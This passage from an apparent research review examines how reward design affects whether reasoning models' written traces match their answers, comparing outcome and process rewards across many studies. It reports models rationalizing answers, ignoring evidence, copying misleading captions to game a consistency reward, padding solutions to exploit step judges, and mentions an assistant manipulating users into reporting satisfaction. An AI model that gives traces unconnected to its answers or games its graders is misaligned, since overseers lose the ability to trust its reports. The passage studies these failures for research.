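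For SpaceR, one of these models, the probability it gave the correct option under an ordinary prompt predicted very well which answers would survive a false start. The prediction scored 0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.637 for Vision-R1, which followed false starts more readily. This fits the idea that SpaceR largely determines its answers independently of the trace, although easy questions could produce part of the pattern.

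Zhao and colleagues also had the models answer with an essentially empty trace. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, and rose by 5 and 6 points in the other two. The models could evidently answer most of these questions without written reasoning. But the damage from false starts shows that they often use a trace when they have one.

Four commercial models, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy, and their traces agreed with their answers more often. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers could not insert text into these models' traces and had to use the prompt to ask for the false start. A trace can also agree with an answer that contradicts the image. When shown four bananas and a caption saying there were none, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly counted four in its trace, but argued that the caption was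 a premise of the puzzle and answered zero.

### Agreement during training, and as part of the reward

To see what training does, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 questions about spatial relations and counting. They trained a second version with 2,100 geometry problems added. For a third, they kept the geometry problems and also added a caption or opening line of reasoning, either true or false, to 40% of the spatial and counting questions.

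Accuracy rose in all three versions. The third became almost as accurate with false captions as without them, though it resisted false starts less well. But in all three, the share of responses with a correct trace that matched the answer diverged from accuracy, and on ordinary questions it generally fell. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than between runs with different training data, so the overall divergence is better supported than any ranking of the three versions.

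The researchers then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if another model judged that the trace agreed with it. This kept traces and answers aligned, but the model relied too heavily on misleading text. When they combined this reward with the added captions, training became unstable and often collapsed. One picture showed carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, with a caption that called the carrots celery. The model copied the caption as its entire trace and answered celery. The version trained with captions but without the new reward wrote its own description of the scene and answered correctly.

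Zhao and colleagues suggest that the new reward favored copying because a copied true caption yields both a correct answer and a matching trace. Half the captions in their training data were true, so a model that copies them is correct 50% of the time, and its trace always matches its answer. If a model that examines the image were correct 70% of the time, but its longer trace matched the answer in only 60% of those cases, it would produce both a correct answer and a matching trace 42% of the time, less often than the model that copies.

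| What earns the reward | Examining the image | Copying the caption |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A correct answer with a matching trace | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| A correct answer, plus a bonus of 0.5 for a matching trace | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Copying is the better strategy when a match is required, but not when a match only earns a bonus. The bonus in the last row comes from *R1-Reward* (2025), which describes training a model to judge answers to visual questions. The model's developers noticed that rewarding only the result reinforced poor reasoning that happened to end in the correct answer. They give the bonus only when the answer is correct, so a model can't earn it by being consistently wrong. Nobody has tested whether this bonus would prevent the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw.

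### Flawed arguments placed in the trace

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open reasoning models for both mismatch and rationalization, using 7,186 text questions in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each question, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but subtly flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument directly after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so the model continued as if it had written the argument itself. They compared the result with the model's ordinary response, and left out questions where the flawed argument supported the conclusion the model had reached unaided.

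A model counted as faithful on a question only if it met three conditions:

- Its ordinary response was consistent from the reasoning to the answer.
- Its response to the inserted argument was also consistent, or the model identified the flaw when it changed course.
- The inserted argument changed either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

The models failed on 49.7% of the questions, most often because they responded inconsistently to the inserted argument. Some dropped the argument without identifying what was wrong with it, and others gave an answer that differed from the conclusion of their new reasoning.

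The last condition makes the score hard to interpret. A model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer fails, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. A high score therefore partly reflects how easily a bad argument sways a model. This may help explain why scores were lowest in code (24%) and mathematics (28%), where a model can often check a step and recover, and highest in law (70%).

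Han and colleagues also compared released versions of two seven-billion-parameter models at different stages of training. The table shows the share of questions on which each version was faithful and, in brackets, the share of questions that remained after filtering.

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% (69%) | 65.9% (42%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% (74%) | 61.4% (70%) |
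| RLVR only | 58.7% (54%) | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR | 46.3% (72%) | 50.9% (73%) |

Adding RLVR after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 13.7 points in MiMo and 10.5 in Olmo, with similar shares of questions remaining. These drops are much too large to be sampling error. Han and colleagues attribute them to the training signals, because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a whole coherent response, while RLVR mainly rewards format and the final answer.

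That explanation does not account for the MiMo version trained with RLVR alone, which scored almost the same as its base model, although this comparison is less reliable because fewer questions remained for that version. The two RLVR versions of MiMo also differed by subject. In mathematics, the one with prior fine-tuning scored 7% and the one without scored 34%, but in law the fine-tuned version scored higher, at 86% compared with 78%. The overall scores cannot rule out the possibility that RLVR made the fine-tuned models better at silently recovering from errors, which would lower their scores without making their traces any worse.

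### Chess models that reason differently after the same training

The training before reinforcement learning can also affect whether a model's written reasoning stays connected to its answers. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on chess. One learned mainly from *Best Move* data, where the model sees a board and immediately names the best move. The other learned mainly from *Best Line* data, where it gives the best sequence of four to six moves by both sides and estimates how much the position changes. Both then received the same reinforcement learning, with rewards based on their answers.

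| | Best Move, before → after RL | Best Line, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the chosen move (1 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| Moves mentioned in the trace that are legal | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% |
| Quality of the reasoning, out of 10 | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

Both models became much better at chess, and both mentioned far fewer illegal moves. The position on the board determines which moves are legal, so the models were making fewer misstatements, even though the reward did not cover the reasoning trace. But the Best Move model increasingly chose moves that did not follow from its reasoning. A single faithfulness score could hide the fact that training reduced one failure while increasing another.

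The quality score averages a judge model's ratings of how effective, efficient and faithful the reasoning is. The judge's faithfulness ratings are informative but noisy, correlating at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers. Best Line data did not fully protect reasoning quality. In smaller runs from the same base model, with a quarter as much data before reinforcement learning, the quality score fell from 4.7 to 3.1 with the Best Line mixture and to 2.4 with the Best Move mixture.

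Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Best Move model chose a move first and then produced reasoning to justify it. That is plausible, because its earlier training had taught it to choose moves without reasoning. They measured the mismatch but did not test whether the choice came first.

In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained several models with outcome rewards on code, mathematics and commonsense questions. The trained models performed just as well when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy rose during training, while the share of correct reasoning traces fell. However, a trace counted as correct only if it skipped no steps, and the traces became shorter late in training. Some of the decline in correct traces may therefore reflect steps that the models no longer needed to write down.

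### The case that outcome rewards favor correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue for the opposite effect. They rely on their proof, described earlier, that GRPO favors correct reasoning if it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

Their evidence uses a stricter version of Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the correct answer. They suspected that when an untrained model catches up with its trained version on Pass@K, many of its successes come from flawed reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), counts an attempt only if the trace and the answer are both correct. If D of a model's G attempts meet this standard, then

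CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts, four with the correct answer but only one of those with a correct trace. Pass@3 is then 1 − 20/120, or 83%, while CoT-Pass@3 is 1 − 84/120, or 30%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR on mathematics. The trained model's lead at every K, mentioned earlier, was on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The 2025 result is especially useful because the base model was released before that competition. Its lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers. In their own training run, the share of correct answers that had correct traces rose from the earliest steps.

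An eight-billion-parameter model judged each trace several times. A trace had to be complete as well as accurate to pass, so the judge may have rejected some terse but valid solutions, which would favor a model trained to write more. The result is also consistent with the low scores for mathematics in *RFEval*, because a model can reason soundly on its own and still drop an inserted error without comment.

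### When flawed reasoning often reaches the correct answer

The argument is strongest on questions that are hard to guess. Let p be the share of traces that are sound, and let a and g be the chances that sound and flawed traces lead to the correct answer. Then

share of correct answers with a sound trace = pa / (pa + (1 − p)g)

The table uses p = 0.3 and a = 0.9, with invented but plausible values of g.

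| Type of answer | Flawed traces that reach it (g) | Correct answers with a sound trace | a − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 0 to 999, as in AIME | 2% | 95% | 0.88 |
| One of four options | 30% | 56% | 0.60 |
| Yes or no | 50% | 44% | 0.40 |

The reward favors sound traces in every row, since a − g is always positive. But when guessing is easy, it favors them less, and more of the reinforced answers have flawed traces.

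The argument also treats all flawed traces alike, although some succeed much more often than others. Suppose a model usually misreads a type of image but has learned a useful pattern in the wording of the questions. As before, the push on each way of answering is its share multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the average success rate, which is 31.7% here.

| Trace | Share | Success rate | Push |
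|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2% | 95% | +0.013 |
| Flawed, using the pattern in the wording | 50% | 50% | +0.092 |
| Flawed in other ways | 48% | 10% | −0.104 |

Flawed traces become less common overall, as Wen and colleagues prove. But the shortcut gains seven times as much as sound reasoning, because it is already common and succeeds more often than average. Sound reasoning would prevail in the long run because it has the highest success rate, but a limited run may sample it too rarely, as happened with the rare tool switches in the puzzle games. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that RLVR can reinforce flawed reasoning when spurious correlations lead to correct answers.

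Flawed reasoning can also survive when a model answers nearly every question correctly, because groups of answers that are all correct provide no training signal. In the training run by Wen and colleagues, accuracy on the easier training questions approached 100% after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Studies of multiple-choice questions about images report the weakness this analysis predicts. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) reports that models often reach the correct option through incorrect or inconsistent reasoning, and that outcome rewards encourage this. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that plain GRPO raised accuracy but made traces and answers agree less often. To test whether an answer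 comes from the trace, its method keeps the trace, shuffles the answer options and has the model choose again. The answer should stay the same even if its letter changes. Rewarding correct answers that pass this test restored the agreement, and accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with plain GRPO on video questions and 1.5 points higher on visual mathematics.

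## Rewarding the steps instead of the answer

An outcome reward doesn't depend on the trace, so an obvious remedy is to reward the trace as well. A process reward scores the quality of the intermediate steps, for example whether a document supports each claim. A person or an automated grader has to judge the steps, which takes more work than checking an answer and can go wrong in new ways.

### One solution scored both ways

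In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example from a model they trained on final answers. The model was asked how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

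| Step | Label based on the answer | Label based on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 1 | 1 |
| "There are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer: 12 | 1 | 0 |

An *outcome reward model* learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct, so every step in the solution has the same label. A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained on labels for the individual steps. People mark the first major mistake in a solution, and that step and all later ones are labeled wrong.

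Once trained, a PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply these probabilities to get one score for the whole solution. If a PRM gave the three steps above 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95, the solution would score 0.09. If the second step were sound and got 0.97, the solution would score 0.90. Developers can use these scores to pick the best of many sampled solutions or to reward a model during training.

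### The first comparisons, in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The outcome-based version sampled 96 solutions to each problem, trained on the ones with correct answers, and repeated the cycle. The process-based version learned to imitate solutions written by people. Human raters then checked the steps behind 200 correct answers from each model.

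| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on final answers left far more faulty reasoning behind the correct ones. The rates of faulty reasoning are rough estimates because they depend on how many raters had to see the mistake. The 19.8% rate for training on final answers falls to 7.9% if both had to see it and rises to 31.7% if one was enough.

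Only one of the models had learned from human reasoning, so they differed in more than their feedback. When Uesato and colleagues trained that model further on final answers, its rate of wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, and its rate of faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not statistically significant. Most of the difference in the table may therefore come from imitating good solutions, and little from harm done by the outcome reward.

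Unexpectedly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with its own training labels (77%), although it had learned only from final answers. Training on its scores instead of directly on answer correctness cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. In the best models, it did as well as the PRM, with faulty reasoning rates of 3.4% and 3.8% respectively. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognize a bad step than to work out the answer.

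They warn against generalizing from this, because in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other fields, bad behavior can produce good outcomes. For example, an assistant can manipulate users into reporting that they are satisfied. Similarly, a model can answer a chart question correctly without using the chart if the answer is predictable.

Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The resulting PRM, fine-tuned from GPT-4, chose among up to 1,860 sampled solutions per test problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose among 100 solutions and was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model.

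Those two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, and changed only the labels. Human labels for all of these would have cost too much, so the large PRM supplied the step labels. The small models with step labels did best at every amount of data.

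Part of the process-supervised models' advantage came from avoiding false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. An answer checker accepts these solutions. When the large PRM replaced the answer checker and judged each solution as a whole, it could reject them, and the outcome-supervised models improved noticeably. They still trailed the process-supervised models, whose training labels showed where each mistake was. These experiments tested only how well the models chose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results do not show that rewarding a model for its steps makes it reason better.

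### Step rewards for reasoning from documents

More recent experiments have trained models on step rewards and tested whether the steps are faithful to a text. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) defines a step as faithful if every claim in it is supported by the supplied passages or follows from them by valid deduction. In its human-labeled test set, built from cases where AI judges disagreed, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer.

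They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO. They rewarded one version of each only for its answer, and the other also for faithfulness, as judged by a PRM. The table gives the average faithfulness of the steps, as judged by Qwen3.5-27B, and the answer score on questions that require combining facts from several passages.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
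|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Faithfulness | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 1.7B | Answer score | 17.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| 4B | Faithfulness | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 4B | Answer score | 49.1 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| 8B | Faithfulness | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| 8B | Answer score | 53.2 | 60.2 | 63.5 |

In the smallest model, the answer reward more than doubled the answer score but lowered faithfulness by about four points, and the step reward more than reversed that fall. Scores from a second judge model, from the Gemma family, showed the same pattern. The evidence from the two larger models is weaker. With the answer reward alone, faithfulness fell by about two points in one and rose slightly in the other, and changes that small may just be variation between training runs.

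The judges were also not independent of the reward. The PRM was trained on labels that three AI models, including Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma model, mostly agreed on. Some of the gain in faithfulness could therefore come from writing steps that these judges tend to score highly. The answer scores do not have this problem, and they improved in every model when Pham and colleagues added the step reward, though often by only a point or two.

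Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, do not add the step judgment to the reward. They use it to decide which parts of an answer the reward should affect. Plain GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage A. In FaithRL, a verifier sets V to 1 if a step uses only the evidence that the question requires, and to 0 otherwise. In its strictest form, the method then gives each step the advantage

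A × V if A is positive, and A × (1 − V) if A is negative

In the first section's hypothetical group of five answers, correct answers had an advantage of +1.22 and incorrect ones −0.82. In a correct answer, a step that reads the chart would get +1.22, and a remark about what such figures usually show would get 0. In an incorrect answer, the good steps would get 0 and only the unsupported ones would get −0.82.

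Training Qwen2.5-7B with FaithRL on questions about sets of documents raised its share of supported steps from 51.4% to 82.5%. Neither plain GRPO nor a related method that penalizes wrong answers raised the share meaningfully. The comparison is somewhat unequal because only FaithRL trained the model on the measured quantity. On mathematics problems unlike those in training, the share rose by 6.5 points, compared with 31.1 on the document questions.

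FaithRL also changes the reward for the answer. A correct answer, or a justified refusal, earns the model's original rate of wrong answers, and a wrong answer costs its original rate of correct ones. With the rates that Gui and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B on the benchmark they trained on, 16.3% and 59.2%, a mistake costs 3.6 times as much as a correct answer earns. They tested the two changes separately, with these averages over three benchmarks:

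| Training | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the new answer reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with the step adjustment | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The step adjustment alone lowered accuracy by five points. The new answer reward did more to prevent wrong answers, which fits the earlier finding that a penalty for mistakes can remove the incentive to guess. Only the combination of the two kept plain GRPO's accuracy while halving its wrong answers.

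### A faithfulness reward that came too early

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to Search-R1, the search agent trained on exact match, by checking whether its reasoning after each search result made proper use of that result. A version of Search-R1 with an added format reward was about as accurate as the standard one, but its faithfulness score was 36%, compared with 61% for the standard one. It often moved from one set of passages to the next query without discussing what it had read. An agent could use a passage without discussing it, so the low score may partly reflect how little the agent wrote.

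Their remedy adds a small bonus for faithful reasoning, weighted at 0.05 compared with 1 for a correct answer. Because a large commercial judge would be too slow and expensive during training, they trained a smaller one to imitate it. On 100 examples, the smaller judge's judgments matched those of one of the researchers 91% of the time.

| Training | Exact match | Reasoning judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
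| Answer reward only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Faithfulness bonus from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Faithfulness bonus phased in after the first pass through the data | 44.7% | 69.7% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an early bonus led the agent to game the faithfulness reward because the agent stopped trying different strategies before it had learned to answer well. The difference in accuracy is probably real, since three repeated runs with the phased-in bonus scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, all above the 43.3% for the early bonus.

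It is less certain whether this amounts to gaming. The early bonus did not make the agent less accurate than the answer reward alone did; it only failed to bring the improvement that the later bonus did. The same small judge also supplied the bonus and measured the result, so a score of 76.6% could mean that the agent used the passages more or that it had learned to produce what the judge scores highly. Only testing with a different judge could show which.

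Other step rewards for search agents are given for finding evidence. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) reports that such a reward helped agents retrieve more of the evidence they needed but barely changed how well they answered once they had it. The reward worked best when it was given for the search that found the evidence. As in the experiments with repeated false claims, finding the right passage and relying on it seem to be separate skills, and rewarding agents for finding it may do little to make them rely on it.

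### When the two rewards compete

In *FaithRL* and *Beyond Correctness*, the right combination of rewards avoided a loss of accuracy. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, show how a combination can fail. They reason that if a trace really leads to its answer, another model should be able to continue it and reach the same answer. They cut each trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three other models finish it from each point. The trace earned one point for each of the nine continuations that matched the original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

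To test the result, they added a hint to the question and measured how often the model credited the hint when it changed the model's answer. They also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately. If it could already answer correctly, the rest of the trace had not been necessary, so a higher score means that the answer depended on more of the trace. The table gives averages over four reasoning benchmarks for Qwen3-14B.

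| Training | Accuracy | Credited the hint | Dependence on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 |
| Correctness reward | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 |
| Faithfulness reward | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 |
| Faithfulness reward, then separate training on answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 |
| Reward for crediting hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 |

Training on either reward alone improved its own target but worsened the other. Training on their sum made the model less accurate and less likely to credit the hint than no training did. The sizes of the rewards may explain the combined result. A correct answer added 3 points, while continuations that matched the trace could add up to 9, so an incorrect trace with seven matches would earn 7 points and a correct one with three matches would earn 6. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that during combined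 training the faithfulness reward rose slowly and the correctness reward stagnated.

They solved this by separating the two goals. They first trained the model on the faithfulness reward, then fine-tuned it on correct answers without applying any training signal to the words of the trace. This kept most of both gains, but three of the four benchmarks have only 120 to 250 questions, so a difference of a point or two is uncertain.

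Rewarding the model for crediting hints raised the targeted measure by over 12 points, but accuracy fell by almost 5, and answers came to depend less on the trace. The model learned to mention hints, but its trace did not reveal more of its reasoning in general.

### A faithfulness reward that changed nothing

A reward can also miss its target completely. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They wanted the decision to come from the written reasoning, so they paid a bonus for correct decisions that did:

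r = 1 + 0.3 × dep for a correct decision, and 0 for an incorrect one

Here dep is 1 if the model decides differently when its reasoning stops partway, and 0 if it decides the same. On a measure that gives speaking and silence equal weight, the model scored 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training for accuracy and 0.549 with the bonus. Scores differed more between random seeds with the same reward than between the two rewards. Dependence did not increase, even though the bonus rewarded it.

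A control experiment suggests why. When Mendi and Bent replaced the removed half of the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. Without any reasoning, the model chose to speak at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Interrupting its reasoning evidently pushed it back towards this habit, whatever the reasoning said. The bonus therefore rewarded the model for having a complete trace, almost regardless of its content. A better bonus would compare the real text with filler. Han and colleagues' score for inserted arguments has a related weakness.

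### Outcome rewards that teach a model to check steps

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) present evidence against the assumption, shared by all of these methods, that good steps need their own reward. They trained a verifier, a model that reads a solution it did not write. The verifier writes out its reasoning, labels each step as right or wrong, and then judges whether the answer is correct. The reward depends only on the final judgment.

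The step labels improved anyway. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first mistake in a solution or recognize that there is none, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on only 3,200 solutions. A larger model trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, though it was older and did not write out its thoughts. When Fan and colleagues had a similar Qwen model give labels without writing any thoughts, training raised its step score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with thoughts.

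They explain the effect with a bound from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

- I(Z; Y | R) is how much the written thoughts Z reveal about which steps are really correct (Y), beyond what the model's internal state R contained before it began to write.
- H(D | R) is how uncertain it still is, given that internal state, whether the solution's answer is correct (D). It is large when the model cannot tell at a glance.
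- H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate P_e. It equals −P_e log₂ P_e − (1 − P_e) log₂(1 − P_e), and is small when the final judgments are usually right.
- H(D | Y, R) is how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who also knows which steps are correct. In mathematics this is close to zero.

If a verifier cannot judge the outcome before reasoning but judges it well afterward, its reasoning must supply the missing information. If the steps also determine the outcome, some of that information must be about the steps. The invented values below show how each condition can fail.

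| Situation | Uncertain at a glance | Subtracted for errors | Uncertain given the steps | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 0.90 | 0.29 (5% errors) | 0.10 | 0.51 bits |
| A shortcut reveals the outcome | 0.20 | 0.29 (5% errors) | 0.10 | none |
| The verifier judges poorly | 0.90 | 0.72 (20% errors) | 0.10 | 0.08 bits |
| The steps hardly determine the outcome | 0.90 | 0.29 (5% errors) | 0.60 | 0.01 bits |

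The bound guarantees less than the experiments showed. The outcome is binary, so the bound cannot exceed one bit, whereas locating the first mistake in an eight-step solution can take about 3.2 bits. Thoughts containing only "this answer is wrong" would satisfy the bound. The main evidence that the verifier finds the actual mistake is therefore its score on ProcessBench.

Fan and colleagues also saw the method fail in the way the bound allows. An older seven-billion-parameter Qwen model quickly improved at judging outcomes, but its step score peaked early and then declined. It had probably learned to recognize wrong solutions without locating the mistake. A model of the same size that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept improving at judging both outcomes and steps.

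Gains were smaller on records of AI agents using tools, where a failure may come from something the agent never did. On questions that the agent answered by gathering facts from several documents, the three verifiers' scores changed by +0.8, +0.8 and −3.2 points. Outcome rewards therefore brought little or no improvement in step checking in the setting most like evidence use, despite working very well in mathematics.

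### When step rewards are worth their cost

Uesato and colleagues' results suggest that an outcome reward is the efficient choice when a task's answers are hard to guess and users need only the answer. It needed a few tokens of human input per problem, while the solutions used for imitation training were hundreds of tokens long. The case for step rewards is stronger when faulty steps often lead to correct answers, or when people will rely on the reasoning trace.

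Step rewards can also help when every sampled answer in a group is right or every one is wrong, so that the outcome reward provides no signal. *ARBOR* (2026), which describes a process reward for search agents, makes this point. A step reward can still distinguish good attempts from bad ones in such a group, but only if it is part of the reward itself. FaithRL's adjustment can't do this because it multiplies an advantage that is zero in these groups.

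The resources needed to score steps depend mostly on where the judge gets the standard it scores them against. FaithRL's verifier added less than 15% to the computation, but only because the dataset already listed the evidence for each question. Other ways of scoring a search agent's steps may require restarting it from many intermediate points and running new searches each time. For an agent that inspects parts of an image, *HaPRL* (2026) reports that recording how people looked for the evidence took 27.6 person-hours. With those recordings as the reference, the agent scored 4.41 points higher than with the best of three references that took less work to produce, although all three improved on the outcome reward.

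AI judges can replace much of the human work. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. A judge trained on these votes did slightly better than one trained on labels from a model that was given the correct answer. Having the answer led that model to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly.

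The new judge then provided the reward for training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, which averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward was a check against the true answer. The reward was the judge's overall verdict after it had gone through the steps, with no separate reward for individual steps. On the two benchmarks that are AIME competitions, the difference was one problem out of 30. Training with a judge that gave no reasons for its labels led to an average of 44.1%, about the same as with the answer check.

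Every such judge makes mistakes that training can exploit. On Pham and colleagues' difficult test set, the best model they tried, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 81 out of 100 at spotting unfaithful steps. The two models they used to measure their training results scored about 75 and 77. Rahman and colleagues also saw models learn to exploit a judge that writes out its checks. Models can exploit the scoring rule too. In one of Rahman and colleagues' formulas, part of the reward is the share of steps that the judge approves. A solution with one bad step in four gets 75% on that part, but it would get 95% if the model added 16 trivial steps. Multiplying the step scores instead favors shorter solutions. If each sound step scores 0.95, a three-step solution gets 0.86 and an equally sound ten-step one gets 0.60.

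GRPO can amplify small errors by the judge, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of a reward's size. EchoSpec left that step out for this reason. If all five answers in a group are correct and the judge adds a tiny bonus to two of them, training discourages the other three exactly as if they had been wrong. If the judge favors a certain style, such groups reinforce that style as strongly as they would correctness, with no difference in correctness to counteract it.

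Using a different judge for evaluation is a basic precaution. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) adds a more specific check. It trains an agent only on a judge's 1-to-7 rating of how well several sources support the agent's answer. For some questions, all the sources trace back to a single origin, so no honest answer deserves more than a 3. A higher rating means that the judge made a mistake or the agent has learned to pass off copies as independent confirmation.

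## Tasks and rewards that make the evidence necessary

According to the two-strategy formula, training moves a model towards reading its evidence when reading earns more reward than guessing. To make reading earn more, a developer can choose questions on which guesses fail and keep the usual reward for a correct answer, or keep the usual questions and give more reward to answers that depend on the evidence.

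### Questions that a guess rarely answers

Ye and colleagues changed the questions by writing a program that places labeled points on a grid, draws the picture and works out the answer. In the pair of pictures described earlier, moving the lowest point, K8, changes the correct answer to the same question from −1 to 6.

Nothing in the wording favors −1 over 6 or any of the other 12 coordinates in use. Before training, Ye and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model answer every training question 16 times without the picture. Of its 46,080 answers, 133 were correct, or about 0.3%, compared with about 25% when it had the picture.

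The model also has to be able to answer the questions correctly some of the time. If it succeeds on 25% of attempts, 76% of groups of five attempts contain both correct and incorrect answers and so provide a training signal. Ye and colleagues call a task *visually resolvable* if it requires the image and the model can learn it.

In a third of the pairs, the target moves, as K8 does. In another third, a different point becomes the lowest. In the rest, the picture changes but the answer stays the same. The questions never name the target, because a model told to look for K8 would not have to work out which point is lowest.

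### What the model learned from the scenes

The model was trained with standard GRPO on 2,880 questions about scenes with 8 or 12 points. Half the questions asked for a coordinate, and the rest asked only which point fitted the description. The table shows the model's accuracy on new scenes with 20 points. The last two rows show its accuracy on easier versions of the question, which were not used in training.

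| How the question identifies the point | Before training | 30 steps, gray canvases | 30 steps, real images | 100 steps, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By description only | 42.5% | 38.5% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| By name | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| By name and an arrow | 61.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |

The trained model's accuracy on the first kind of question was zero when it was tested with gray canvases. Blind training produced essentially none of the improvement on these questions, compared with about half on ordinary geometry questions. Across four pairs of runs, the models trained on real images scored an average of 35 points higher than those trained blind.

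This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the model trained on gray canvases rarely earned a reward for a correct answer. At a success rate of 0.3%, only about 1.5% of groups of five contain a correct answer, so the model had little to learn from. The result confirms that the questions offer no shortcut, but it doesn't show what a model learns when a shortcut is available and earns rewards.

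Ye and colleagues tested that separately by keeping the real images and adding a written description of each one to the prompt, so the model could often answer from the text. By step 30, it was right on 97% to 99% of the training questions, about as often as without the descriptions. But when tested with the image alone, it had improved by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the models trained without descriptions.

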